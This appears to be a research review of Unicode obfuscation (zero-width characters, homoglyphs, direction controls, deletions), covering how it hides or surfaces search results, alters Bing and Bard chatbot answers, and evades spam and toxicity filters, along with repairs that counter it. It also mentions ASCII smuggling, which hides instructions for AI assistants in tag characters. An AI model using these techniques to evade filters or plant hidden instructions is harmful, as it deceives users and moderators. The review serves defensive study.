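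The changes were much heavier than the one to five edits in most of the toxicity tests. Invisible characters went between every two letters, and homoglyphs replaced every character. The researchers chose these homoglyphs at random. Some probably looked odd, since the researchers added a second set for Elasticsearch, picked by hand to look more natural. The two kinds of deletion also left visible traces in most browsers.

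To measure how well each type of change hid pages, the researchers searched for each article's ordinary title among only the pages altered in that way. The target page therefore did not compete with unaltered copies or the rest of the web, and an engine that recognised the altered title should have found it easily. The raw scores appear in the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024).

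| Change | Hidden on Google | Hidden on Bing | Hidden on Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Deletion with backspace | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Deletion with delete character | 96% | 71% | 100% |

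In the paper's summary table, hiding on Google rose from the control by 100 percentage points for homoglyphs and zero-width spaces, but by only 1 point for non-joiners and 2 for joiners. On Bing, it rose by 98 points for all four. These differences are so large that the incomplete indexing hardly matters.

Boucher and colleagues conclude that Google already had protection against the two joining characters, though it may ignore them simply because they are part of normal spelling in languages such as Persian. They found no sign of protection on Bing. Bing's scores for reorderings and deletions were lower because an ordinary query still found between a fifth and two-fifths of those pages. The paper doesn't explain why it found them.

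Hiding a page doesn't require the searcher to do anything unusual, since a person who types the title normally will miss the altered page. The researchers warn that someone could use this to make court disclosures or patents hard to find. This would most affect people who rely on a search to show that a document doesn't exist.

### Finding altered pages with altered queries

To measure surfacing, the researchers searched the whole experimental site, which held all eight versions of every article, for titles altered in the same way as the target. The table shows how often the target appeared in the first ten results and the difference from the control in percentage points.

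| Change | Found on Google | Difference | Found on Bing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | – | 98% | – |
| Zero-width space | 45% | +6 | 87% | −11 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 45% | +6 | 93% | −5 |
| Zero-width joiner | 34% | −5 | 73% | −25 |
| Homoglyphs | 97% | +58 | 71% | −27 |
| Reordering | 98% | +59 | 100% | +2 |
| Deletion with backspace | 20% | −19 | 40% | −58 |
| Deletion with delete character | 18% | −21 | 57% | −41 |

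The paper's summary table lists only the differences, which makes Bing look safer than it was. Bing found 98% of the unaltered pages with unaltered queries, so no change could score higher than +2. Its score of −5 for non-joiners means it still found 93% of the altered pages. Comparing engines by these differences is even more misleading. For zero-width spaces, Google's +6 means it found 45% of the altered pages, while Bing's −11 means it found 87%.

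Google's control score was probably low because Google ignored joiners and non-joiners. It therefore treated three of the eight versions of each article as identical, and the researchers suspect that it showed only one of the three. If so, each of the three should appear about a third of the time. The actual figures were 39%, 45% and 34%, which add up to slightly more than one version per search.

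Zero-width spaces also scored 45% on Google, but for a different reason. The ordinary query never found those pages, so they weren't duplicates of the unaltered version in Google's index.

For only certain people to find a page, the altered query must return it and the ordinary query must not. If both tests covered the same indexed pages, at least 97% of the pages with homoglyphs met both conditions on Google, compared with at most 1% of those with non-joiners. On Bing, the share was 71% for homoglyphs and 93% for non-joiners. Deletions mostly made pages hard for anyone to find on Google, which is less useful for misleading a chosen audience.

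Boucher and colleagues attribute the uneven surfacing scores on Bing to the small number of indexed pages. A small sample can explain the gap between 71% and 73%, but probably not the fall from 98% to 71%, because even with only 50 pages, the usual 95% margin around 71% would be about 13 points.

The bigger limitation is that the altered pages competed only with other pages on the same small site. On the open web, a page with a rare spelling has few direct competitors, which should help it rank. But a search engine may also correct the query, or rank well-known sites higher even if they match only part of it. The surfacing scores don't reflect any of these effects.

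### An odd result on Elasticsearch

On Elasticsearch, altered queries found 99% of the altered pages for every type of change except inserting a zero-width space between every two letters, where they found none.

The researchers infer that Elasticsearch ignored zero-width spaces in queries but kept them in the index. An altered query would then behave like an ordinary one and miss the altered page. But they also tested pages with zero-width spaces only in the titles, in random numbers, and Boucher reports that ordinary queries found none of those pages while altered queries found 99%. Because the two kinds of query gave different results, Elasticsearch can't simply have been ignoring the character in that test.

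Alternatively, Elasticsearch may have treated each zero-width space as a break between words. A title with one between every two letters would then split into single letters, which also occur on many other pages. With fewer zero-width spaces, the title would split into longer fragments that are rare enough to identify the page. Examining how Elasticsearch split the text would settle the question, but the study didn't do this.

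### Altered questions on the open web

To test the engines beyond their own site, the researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions at random from a public dataset. They made one, three, five, seven or nine changes at random positions in each question and compared the results with those for the original. The table gives the average disruption for nine changes.

| Change | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
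| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% |
| Reordering | 99% | 98% |
| Deletion | 66% | 90% |

Google returned only about a quarter of its usual results, and Bing about an eighth, when the question contained nine homoglyphs. For most types of change, disruption grew gradually with the number of changes, probably because one change at a random position often lands in an unimportant word. Reorderings were the exception, as just three removed about nine-tenths of Google's usual results.

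Search results can vary even when someone repeats the same query, and the study reports no test of that. Google's 2% figure for zero-width joiners gives an indirect estimate of this variation for that engine. If Google ignored the joiners, those queries were in effect repeats, so ordinary variation can't explain much of Google's other figures. Bing has no similarly low figure, so ordinary variation could explain part of its disruption, though hardly most of it.

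Nine non-joiners replaced 21% of results on the open web, which is harder to explain. Boucher and colleagues describe Google as resistant to non-joiners, and the hiding test supports that. Google may have treated the character differently in queries than in pages.

The altered queries returned 26,404 results that the unaltered queries had not. The most common sources were ordinary sites, led by Wikipedia with 1,351 results and ResearchGate, a site for academic papers, with 1,132. But the ten most common sites supplied only 18% of the total, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the rest were malicious. A disrupted search can still answer the question, for example if a different Wikipedia article contains the same fact.

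Some odd pages came up repeatedly, and the five most frequent all came from Bing searches with reordered text. Four of them had spaces, hyphens or similar breaks between letters in their addresses or text. The fifth, a damaged NASA PDF about aerosols, appeared 80 times across 59 queries. Bing probably split the reordered questions into fragments and matched them with pages whose text was similarly broken up. If so, these pages are accidental examples of surfacing on the open web, since nobody planted them for the test.

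### The Bing and Bard chatbots

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's chatbot was called Bard. Both listed web sources with their answers. The researchers gave each chatbot the titles from their wiki in a fresh session and compared the sources and wording of its answers with those for the unaltered title. They measured similarity in wording with chrF, which scores how many short character sequences two texts share.

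| Change | Bing, sources lost | Bing, fall in text similarity | Bard, sources lost | Bard, fall in text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 23% | 30% | 37% | 61% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 18% | 35% | 28% | 53% |
| Zero-width joiner | 27% | 36% | 23% | 52% |
| Homoglyphs | 93% | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| Reordering | 100% | 92% | 100% | 94% |
| Deletion with backspace | 33% | 39% | 40% | 61% |
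| Deletion with delete character | 35% | 40% | 36% | 62% |

Homoglyphs and reorderings changed nearly everything. The smaller figures are less certain, because chatbots often answer the same question in different words. The paper doesn't say whether its control compared the first answer with a second answer to the same title or with itself. If it was compared with itself, ordinary variation could account for most of the effect of invisible characters and deletions. But that variation can't exceed the lowest figure in each column, so it can't explain the results for homoglyphs and reorderings.

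The language model may have misread the altered title, or it may have read the title correctly but passed the altered spelling to the search engine. The test can't distinguish between these causes. Replacing every character in a short title is also an extreme change, and a single homoglyph might have had much less effect.

Boucher and colleagues conclude that both chatbots were highly vulnerable to "manipulation". Their results show that the answers changed, but not that anyone could choose the new answer. To test whether anyone could, they would have needed to check whether the chatbots cited the altered pages.

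### Summaries and plagiarism checks

The same study tested two kinds of software related to search. The first was summarising software, which services can use to shorten web pages for readers. The researchers used a program to alter 500 news articles until one summarising model produced text that had almost nothing in common with its original summaries. They measured the overlap with BLEU, which compares sequences of words and gives 1 for identical texts. They had set the program a target of 0.1 or less, so reaching that score on the first model isn't surprising. But the same altered articles also scored below 0.2 on two other models that the program had never queried.

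A summary with a low score can still be of some use. In the published examples, summaries that scored about 0.2 covered the right subject but left out the main points. Unlike the search tests, the summary test needs no altered query, because the altered text is already on the page.

The second was Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which the researchers tested by hand with 50 famous quotations. It missed all of them under every type of change they tried. They left out deletions because the web browser applied them before the text reached Grammarly. The paper doesn't report how many of the unaltered quotations the checker recognised, so it could have missed some of them even without the changes.

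### Copied queries and typed queries

People who type a query enter ordinary characters, even after seeing an altered spelling. The surfacing and disruption results therefore apply only to people who copy the altered text or use a browser function to search for selected words. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, states that the attack requires copying and pasting.

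The same summary claims that anyone who can get a user to paste such a string "can control the results seen by that user". This goes further than the experiments, which showed strong control on a site of a few hundred pages and heavy disruption on the open web, but didn't show a planted page appearing in the results of an ordinary web search.

The study correctly argues that the method needs to work on only some people, but it has no data on how many people paste their queries. People are probably most likely to paste long or unfamiliar names, since short everyday words are easier to type. For the method to work, they would also have to trust the first page of results without looking further or going straight to a source they know.

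### Can researchers repeat the tests?

The results describe the engines as they were by mid-2023. Boucher and colleagues notified the companies before publication and suggested that engines warn users about altered queries or clean up text before indexing it. Google and Microsoft may have changed their systems since then. The 2024 thesis reports the same search experiments and no new ones, and Boucher says only that the engines were vulnerable "at the time of our experiments".

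The Bing test can no longer be repeated exactly, because the researchers used programming interfaces that Microsoft retired on 11 August 2025. Microsoft gave developers three months' notice, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). It recommended replacing the interfaces with a service that supplies Bing results to AI agents, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025). A test through that service would measure the agent as well as the search engine.

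Only existing customers can still use Google's interface, and Google will discontinue it on 1 January 2027, according to its *Custom Search JSON API* page. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announcement directs these customers to another product for searching up to 50 domains. One domain would be enough to repeat the hiding and surfacing tests, although the new product may process text differently. To search the whole web, customers have to ask Google for access to a separate service.

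Someone could run a smaller test without any of these interfaces by pasting the 100 questions into the public search pages by hand, once unaltered and once with each of the six types of change, for 700 searches per engine. This would also be closer to what users experience, since the public pages may correct or reinterpret a query in ways the interfaces didn't.

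## How often does this appear in real traffic, and does it get through?

Character-level obfuscation appears in real traffic, at times in over two million emails a day, but field studies give no reliable figure for how much of it gets through. The best email figures come from a company that measured its own filter. The social media studies mostly count posts that stayed online, which leaves out whatever moderators removed.

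### A campaign that split the word "funding"

The largest documented case is a wave of emails in early 2026 that offered business loans and credit lines. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how the senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to hide them from filters.

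The character came from Unicode's Tags block, a set of 128 code points that mirror ASCII, most of which are invisible. Security researchers had made the block well known through "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker hides instructions in a text for an AI assistant to read. Microsoft's researchers found the loan offers while searching email for such instructions, but the sample they examined contained none (Microsoft, 2026).

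The researchers' first search rule flagged every email containing a character from Unicode's Tags block. It also caught the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode encodes with tag characters, so the researchers excluded those. Most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as test emails from security researchers, but the number of matches then rose sharply.

| Date in 2026 | Emails matching the rule |
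|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | about 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | over 1.3 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | over 2.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | roughly 80% fewer per weekday than at first |
| After Friday 15 May | a sharp drop, then low levels until mid-June |

The volume fell almost to zero every weekend, as you'd expect from scheduled bulk sending. About 96% of the emails that the rule flagged came from this one campaign. The campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

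These figures don't give a general rate of obfuscated spam. Hardly any spam used tag characters in January, but millions of emails did by mid-February. Microsoft doesn't report how many emails it handled in total, and the rule doesn't cover zero-width spaces or homoglyphs.

Dalmiere and colleagues found homoglyphs in one of the 386 French phishing emails they studied. This gives a very rough rate of 0.3%, though the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.4%.

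### What "over 99%" counts

Microsoft reports that its filter, Defender for Office 365, flagged over 99% of messages using checks that don't depend on spotting tag characters. These checks cover the sender's reputation, the links and the wording, among other things. The filter can also turn a message into an image and read the visible text from it.

The percentage counts messages that at least one of these other checks flagged. Microsoft doesn't say how many messages it blocked, moved to a junk folder or delivered. If the other checks missed 1% of the messages on the peak day, that would be about 23,700 messages, and the tag-character rule could still have caught some or all of them.

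The figure also doesn't show whether the invisible characters helped the senders. To show that, Microsoft would have to report how often the same checks flagged the same emails without those characters. If the checks flagged 99.9% of the ordinary versions and 99.1% of the altered ones, both rates would be over 99%, but the checks would have missed nine times as many altered emails as ordinary ones.

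Microsoft measured its own product in a post that also advertises it, and the post doesn't include the data an outsider would need to check the result. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* says the campaign "failed", which goes too far. Even if Microsoft's filter stopped nearly everything, the figure doesn't cover people who use other email services.

The senders also took care with the signals that other checks rely on, sending the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. Most links led to that company's own tracking addresses. On 9 February the senders spread the emails over 148 domains, so even the busiest, with 30,442 emails, accounted for only about 2% of the day's total. The emails combined disguised wording with a good sender reputation, which can weaken a layered filter. If Microsoft's figure is right, its other checks still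 worked against these emails.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system gives altered messages the same verdicts as ordinary ones and treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious. It didn't say what the verdicts were, so both versions may have passed. The service evidently carried large numbers of these emails for three months.

### The same rule on a busy day and a quiet day

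Microsoft recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign because ordinary mail rarely contains them. The share of flagged messages that are spam depends on how many spammers are using the characters that day.

As an illustration, assume that all 21,000 matches on 8 February were harmless and that the same number of harmless emails match every day. On 9 February, the share of flagged emails that were spam would then be

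(1,300,000 − 21,000) / 1,300,000 = 98.4%.

The other two rows in the table use invented totals.

| Day | Flagged | Harmless | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 1,300,000 | 21,000 | 98.4% |
| Weaker phase of the campaign | 300,000 | 21,000 | 93% |
| Quiet day with 100 spam emails | 21,100 | 21,000 | 0.5% |

The rule and its false positive rate are the same in all three rows, and that rate may be tiny. If a service handled a billion harmless emails a day, 21,000 wrong flags would be 0.002% of them, so Microsoft can fairly call the characters a "low-false-positive indicator". But if a service blocked every email with a tag character, almost all the emails it blocked on a quiet day would be harmless.

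The assumed figure of 21,000 harmless matches may be too high. A caption in the same post describes a baseline in the "low thousands" up to 8 February, which is hard to reconcile with 21,000 on that date. With 3,000 harmless matches a day, 99.8% of the rule's matches would be correct on 9 February, but still only 3% on the quiet day.

The campaign accounted for 96% of flagged emails. Microsoft says the other 4% came from unrelated senders, mainly security gateways and personal mailbox providers. If all of those were harmless, 96% of the emails the rule flagged were spam. This is slightly below the illustration's 98.4%, which could be because the 96% is an average that includes days with less spam, but Microsoft doesn't say what period it covers.

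Microsoft suggests combining the rule with a check for finance-themed sender names. This should remove most of the false positives on low-volume days, but it would miss spammers who use tag characters to sell something else.

### Spam sent through home connections

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, recorded spam on its way to mail servers, so they could capture messages that a server would refuse, which studies of mailboxes miss. They ran relay points for three residential proxy services, which pass customers' traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from a household. Between June and December 2022, these relay points carried 549,424 different messages addressed to almost 2.3 million people. The researchers read a sample, matched the rest to 179 templates and concluded that every message was spam.

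Some of the spammers used homoglyphs, along with paraphrasing and complicated encodings. Four templates that spread malware accounted for 86% of the messages. In the study's example, an email gives the password 9323 in Unicode's mathematical digits. If the password opened an attached file, the spammer may have wanted to stop a security scanner from finding the password and opening the file.

Huang and colleagues don't say how many messages contained homoglyphs. Some templates produced tens of thousands of messages, so the number depends heavily on which templates used homoglyphs.

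Mail servers accepted 104,299 of the messages, or 19%, including some from every template, though an accepted message can still end up in a junk folder. The study attributes 69% of the failures to content filtering and 30% to blocklists of sending addresses. Those shares can't apply to all the failed connections, because in about 76% of connections the server disconnected before the sender had named a recipient, so a content filter had nothing to read. By the study's figures, only about a fifth of the failed connections got as far as sending the message. The 69% probably covers only failures for which the server gave a reason.

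This data includes both the spammers' messages and the servers' responses, so it could have shown whether homoglyphs help spam get through. However, the researchers don't report a comparison of acceptance rates for messages with and without homoglyphs.

### Altered spellings written by real users

*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) provides the best evidence that people alter words themselves on social media. Le and colleagues extracted over 600,000 perturbations from text that users had written online, then used them to build an attack program called ANTHRO and to train a BERT classifier. The classifier handled noisy human writing better than Perspective did, though its training examples included altered spellings of the same kind.

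The number is large, but calculating a rate would require dividing it by the amount of text searched. Even that rate would include words that people had altered as a joke or for emphasis.

Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied offensive tweets containing homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how emojis and homoglyphs affect language research, cites their work as evidence that homoglyphs can disrupt hate-speech detection. A collection of such tweets confirms that people post them, but it can't show what share of offensive tweets contain homoglyphs.

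*Data interference* also describes homoglyphs as widespread on social media and mentions that typefaces help build brands and online identities. Many people presumably use unusual letters because they like the look, so a count of homoglyphs would overstate the number of attempts to evade moderation.

### Toxic posts about romance games

The most detailed figures for abuse come from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Otome games are romance games aimed mainly at women. The researchers collected 239,880 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and 380,165 from Reddit, dated January 2024 to May 2025, including some about other games for comparison.

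The researchers used language models to label posts as toxic and explain each decision. They called a word a "toxic span" if it appeared in both the post and the explanation. This produced 4,013 different spans from Weibo and 606 from Reddit, which they sorted by how the writer had varied the wording.

| Variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
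| Sound-alikes, lookalikes or symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji in place of words | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

The headline figure of nearly 40% is mostly slang, such as the insult "salty", which is spelled normally and so isn't character-level obfuscation. The relevant row is the third, with about 200 spans on Weibo and two on Reddit. That row also includes sound-alikes, such as the Chinese for "spicy chicken", which users write because it sounds like the word for "garbage". Lookalikes alone must therefore make up less than 5%.

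The method probably missed some altered words. If a model's explanation used the normal spelling, the altered spelling in the post had no match and was not counted. For Reddit, Zhang and colleagues extracted only runs of letters, which would split a word containing a digit. They call their percentages lower bounds because the analysis starts with posts that their models classified as toxic. Their Weibo model missed 20% of toxic posts, often because of sound-alikes or abbreviations.

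The percentages also count each different span once, however often people used it. Variation was much more common when counted by post, appearing in 16,700 of 24,311 toxic Weibo posts (69%). The study doesn't give a separate figure for posts with sound-alikes or lookalikes. The total of 24,311 is also puzzling, because the study labels 22.2% of the 122,622 posts in its general otome group on Weibo as toxic, which would be about 27,200 posts from that group alone.

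### Does moderation miss the most visible posts?

Toxic Weibo posts with some variation received 26.76 comments on average, compared with 8.37 for those without. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this in an appendix that moderation "disproportionately misses the most visible toxic content". In the main text, they say only that such wording may get around Weibo's limits on a post's visibility.

The comparison can't support the stronger claim because it measures engagement rather than removals. The researchers excluded posts marked as deleted or removed, so they can't tell which kind of post moderators caught more often.

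Two invented cases show the problem. In each, people write 1,000 toxic posts with varied wording and 1,000 with plain wording. A popular post gets 100 comments and a quiet one gets 5. Moderators leave up all 1,000 posts with varied wording. Of these, 240 are popular and 760 are quiet, so the average is 27.8 comments per post.

In the first case, 240 of the plain posts are also popular, but moderators remove 200 of them. The remaining 800 plain posts average 9.75 comments. Moderation really has missed the popular posts with varied wording.

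In the second case, only 50 of the plain posts were ever popular, and moderators removed nothing. The plain posts again average 9.75 comments. A researcher who sees only the surviving posts gets the same two averages in both cases, even though wording had no effect on moderation in the second.

There are good reasons to expect something like the second case. Most of the variation is slang, and fans may be more likely to reply to posts that use their community's terms. Longer posts have more room for slang and may also attract more comments. A few viral posts could raise the average considerably, and the study doesn't report medians.

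The dataset also contains 7,611 toxic posts without disguised wording, and those stayed online too, so a toxic post evidently didn't need disguise to remain on Weibo. Determining whether disguise helped would require the removal rates for both kinds of post.

### Why surviving posts give a biased estimate

Survivorship bias is the error that arises when a sample contains only the cases that made it through some selection. Here the selection is moderation, the very thing that researchers want to measure. If a is the share of toxic posts that people alter, and moderators leave up a fraction s of the altered posts and p of the plain ones, then the altered share of the surviving posts is

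a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × p).

A researcher who collects surviving posts can measure only the result of this formula. Very different situations can produce the same result, as these invented figures show.

| Altered share of posts written | Altered posts that survive | Plain posts that survive | Altered share of surviving posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 25% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
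| 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |

The researcher finds that 25% of toxic posts are altered in all three rows. Altering a post triples its chance of getting through in the first row, has no effect in the second, and lowers that chance in the third, perhaps because the platform treats unusual characters as suspicious.

If obfuscation works, it will be more common among surviving posts than among all the posts people write. In the first row, people altered only 10% of their toxic posts. Using a detector to find toxic posts usually biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because detectors tend to miss altered posts. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

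Samples of user-reported phishing emails have the same weakness, since people mostly report what has reached their inbox. If homoglyphs were very good at getting past filters, they should be more common among reported emails than among all phishing emails. They were rare in the French sample, which suggests that few phishing senders there used them successfully in 2024. The sample doesn't show whether the trick failed or hardly anyone tried it.

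To estimate the evasion rate on social media, researchers would have to record posts as soon as they appear and check later which ones the platform removed. This would still miss posts that an automatic filter blocked before publication. Only the platform has records of those, so an outside team would need access to them or would have to submit test posts.

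## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Simple cleaning steps can undo invisible characters, reorderings and deletions almost completely. Homoglyphs are harder to undo because software has to recover the letter a reader sees, and no list of lookalikes is complete. The most effective repair measured for them uses a language model to restore the ordinary spelling. Most repairs also damage some legitimate text, but a service can limit the harm by cleaning only the copy its detector reads and publishing the original.

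### One string through three repairs

Suppose someone alters the phrase "free garden map". They write "free" in full-width letters, which are Latin letters as wide as Chinese characters, put a zero-width space inside "garden", and replace the a in "map" with a Cyrillic а. The table shows the effect of three repairs applied in turn, with a dot in place of the zero-width space.

| Step | Text afterwards | Effect |
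|---|---|---|
| None | ｆｒｅｅ gar·den mаp | – |
| Remove invisible characters | ｆｒｅｅ garden mаp | "garden" is one word again |
| Apply NFKC, a standard Unicode normalisation | free garden mаp | the full-width letters become ordinary ones, but the Cyrillic а stays |
| Map lookalikes to Latin letters | free garden map | the Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a |

A filter that ran only NFKC would still fail to recognise "garden" and "map".

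### Removing invisible characters

To remove invisible characters, the software deletes a fixed set of code points before the text reaches the detector. If those characters are the only change, the detector receives exactly the original wording. Boucher and colleagues suggest this for many kinds of language software, because the characters mostly control formatting and rarely affect meaning. Some tokenizers, such as the one in Salman and colleagues' BERT spam filter, seem to do it already.

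A filter that deletes only zero-width spaces and joiners would miss the tag characters in the loan emails of early 2026. Unicode gives all of these characters the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so developers don't need to compile their own list. The property also covers direction controls, and a filter has to apply the reordering they specify before it deletes them.

Deleting every character with this property would damage legitimate text, as the Persian and Sinhala examples in the first section show. The Unicode Consortium cites the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is misspelled without a zero-width non-joiner. Khmer writers put zero-width spaces between words, so deleting them runs the words together.

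Removing invisible characters also breaks some emoji. The emoji of a woman at a computer is a woman and a laptop linked by a zero-width joiner, and without the joiner it displays as two separate pictures. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are each a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a region code, so without the tags all three display as the same black flag.

Most of this harm affects only what people see, so the service can avoid it by publishing the original text. The detector can still lose some meaning. For example, it would read the Persian word for "a letter" as "names of", though such confusions probably very rarely change a toxicity verdict.

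A service can also keep joiners only where they matter. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. They also allow either joiner after a virama, a sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts. Latin letters meet neither condition, so a service following these rules would remove a joiner from "funding" and keep the one in the Persian word. The Consortium expects this to take little extra processing because joiners are rare.

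The rules work less well for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. In most other positions where the rules allow a joiner, it makes no visible difference to Tamil text. A service would also need an exception for emoji, because the Consortium wrote the rules for names, not running text.

### Standard Unicode normalisation

NFKC replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of others, so full-width letters, ligatures and mathematical alphabets become plain letters. It does not change the Cyrillic а, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter from the Latin a.

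A script by paultendo checked NFKC against the 1,402 characters that Unicode's lookalike data maps to a single Latin letter or digit. NFKC converts 797 of them to plain letters or digits, including many styled letters that a reader would notice. It leaves the other 605, which include the Cyrillic lookalikes that readers miss.

Standard normalisation did not, on average, bring real disguised tweets closer to versions that people had corrected by hand. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) tested NFKD, which converts the same variants as NFKC but splits accented letters into two characters. The average similarity to the corrected tweets was 0.53 both with NFKD and without any repair, where 1 is a perfect match. They didn't test NFKC, but it would almost certainly have done no better, because most of the homoglyphs in their data were Cyrillic and neither form converts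 Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

NFKC is cheap to run, though it does remove some real distinctions. For example, it turns 10² into 102.

### Mapping lookalikes to a common form

The Unicode Consortium publishes a method for checking whether two names look alike. It converts each name to a "skeleton" in four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete the characters that normally display nothing.
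3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, the character or sequence that represents everything of that shape.
4. Split accented letters again, in case the replacements introduced any.

Two names are confusable if the method converts them to the same string, called a skeleton. "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" and "paypal" with a Latin "a" have the same skeleton, so a registration system can reject one as an imitation of the other.

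A prototype isn't always the letter a reader would expect. The digit 1 becomes a lowercase l, and m almost certainly becomes the two letters "rn". The evidence for m is a bug report by michaelbutler, which shows that a PHP library's lookalike file lists "rn" as the only match for m and "vv" as the only match for w. Unicode's own data always maps a single character to either a character or a sequence, so if the library took the pair from there, m must map to "rn" and not the reverse.

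With that mapping, "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern". This is useful for comparing names, because the two words can look the same in small type. But "rnodern" is probably absent from the training data of a classifier trained on ordinary spelling, so the classifier would fail to recognise either word. The repair would also turn the phrase in the earlier example into "free garden rnap", damaging a word it was supposed to restore.

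The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons as a normalised form of names. A developer could train a classifier on skeletons so that it learns their odd spellings, but skeletons can change with each Unicode version. A simpler option is a map that turns lookalikes into ordinary letters and leaves ordinary letters unchanged.

The lookalike map should run after NFKC, because the two disagree on 31 characters. For example, Unicode's lookalike data maps the long s in old printing (ſ) to f, which it resembles, but NFKC correctly maps it to s. If the lookalike map runs first, "teſt" becomes "teft".

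Another 16 of the 31 are styled versions of the capital I, which the lookalike data maps to l. The developer calls these conflicts harmless if NFKC runs first, which is true for the usernames the post covers but not for a text filter. If someone writes "help" with a mathematical I in place of the l, NFKC produces "heIp", which looks right on screen but doesn't match "help".

No map from lookalike characters to Latin letters is complete. The developer paultendo used a program to compare character shapes and found 793 Latin lookalikes that Unicode's data doesn't list (*793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*). Of these, 377 resemble l, i or j, which are little more than vertical strokes. Some come from rare scripts such as Nabataean, so many devices may show a placeholder box instead of the lookalike.

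Transliteration programs are a poor substitute for a lookalike map because they convert letters by sound. The Cyrillic р looks like a p but sounds like an r, so "аpрle", written with a Cyrillic а and р, becomes "aprle". Cooper and colleagues found that two such programs, Unidecode and cyrtranslit, each raised the similarity between real tweets and their corrected versions from 0.53 to 0.69.

### Asking a language model to restore the spelling

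Cooper and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to correct disguised tweets in two ways. In the direct method, the model received the tweet as posted and replaced the non-Latin characters with the right letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model filled in the blanks. Both prompts included a few worked examples.

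They then ran four hate-speech detectors on 700 real tweets, without training the detectors further. The table shows the lowest and highest result among the four.

| Version of the tweets | Similarity to hand-corrected text | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | 0.53 | 16–57% | 0.24–0.52 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.57 | 20–45% | 0.31–0.47 |
| Llama, direct | 0.65 | 30–59% | 0.43–0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 40–72% | 0.49–0.62 |
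| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 49–84% | 0.56–0.69 |
| Corrected by hand | 1 | 51–84% | 0.57–0.71 |

Direct correction by GPT-4o-mini brought every detector within three points of its recall on hand-corrected text. It also raised every detector's precision compared with the tweets as posted. But two detectors flagged so many more tweets that their false positives also increased, roughly threefold for one of them. Correcting the spelling isn't enough to make a weak detector accurate, since about four in ten flags were wrong even on hand-corrected tweets.

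Filling in the blanks with the wrong model can make detection worse. With Llama, three of the four detectors caught fewer hateful tweets than they had before any repair. A blank removes the shape of the letter, which is often the best clue. In 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings that the researchers collected, every letter was a homoglyph, so the model would have received only blanks.

The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, a lookalike map, which might have repaired most of these tweets with a tiny fraction of the computation. Besides the two transliteration programs, Cooper and colleagues tested only NFC and NFKD, which can't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The language model probably has an advantage with characters that no map lists yet, and the researchers found new homoglyphs in their tweets every year from 2009 to 2022.

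A model instructed to replace all non-Latin characters may also rewrite a genuine Russian or Greek quotation. The tests covered only homoglyphs of Latin letters, so they don't show how well language models would handle the other three families.

### Resolving direction controls and deletions

A message can store "gnidnuf" with a direction control that reverses it on screen, so readers see "funding". A filter that only deletes the control is left with "gnidnuf". To recover "funding", the filter has to work out the display order with Unicode's bidirectional algorithm before passing the text to the detector.

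When a person sees the text before software processes it, as in a translation app, Boucher and colleagues suggest deleting the control characters from the displayed text instead. The person then sees "gnidnuf" and knows that something is wrong.

Converting a whole message to display order would spell Hebrew and Arabic words backwards, because computers store these scripts in reading order and display order lists letters from left to right. A filter should therefore reorder only the Latin text that an explicit direction control has reversed. The Unicode Consortium's method for comparing names can skip reordering when a name has no right-to-left letters. Filters shouldn't copy this shortcut, because a direction control can reverse Latin letters too.

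To counter deletion characters, the filter can apply each backspace and remove the stray letter before it. But where the browser ignores backspaces, someone could write "funding" followed by seven of them, and readers would see the word while the filter erased it. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few applications need these characters, so it is safer to reject them or show a warning.

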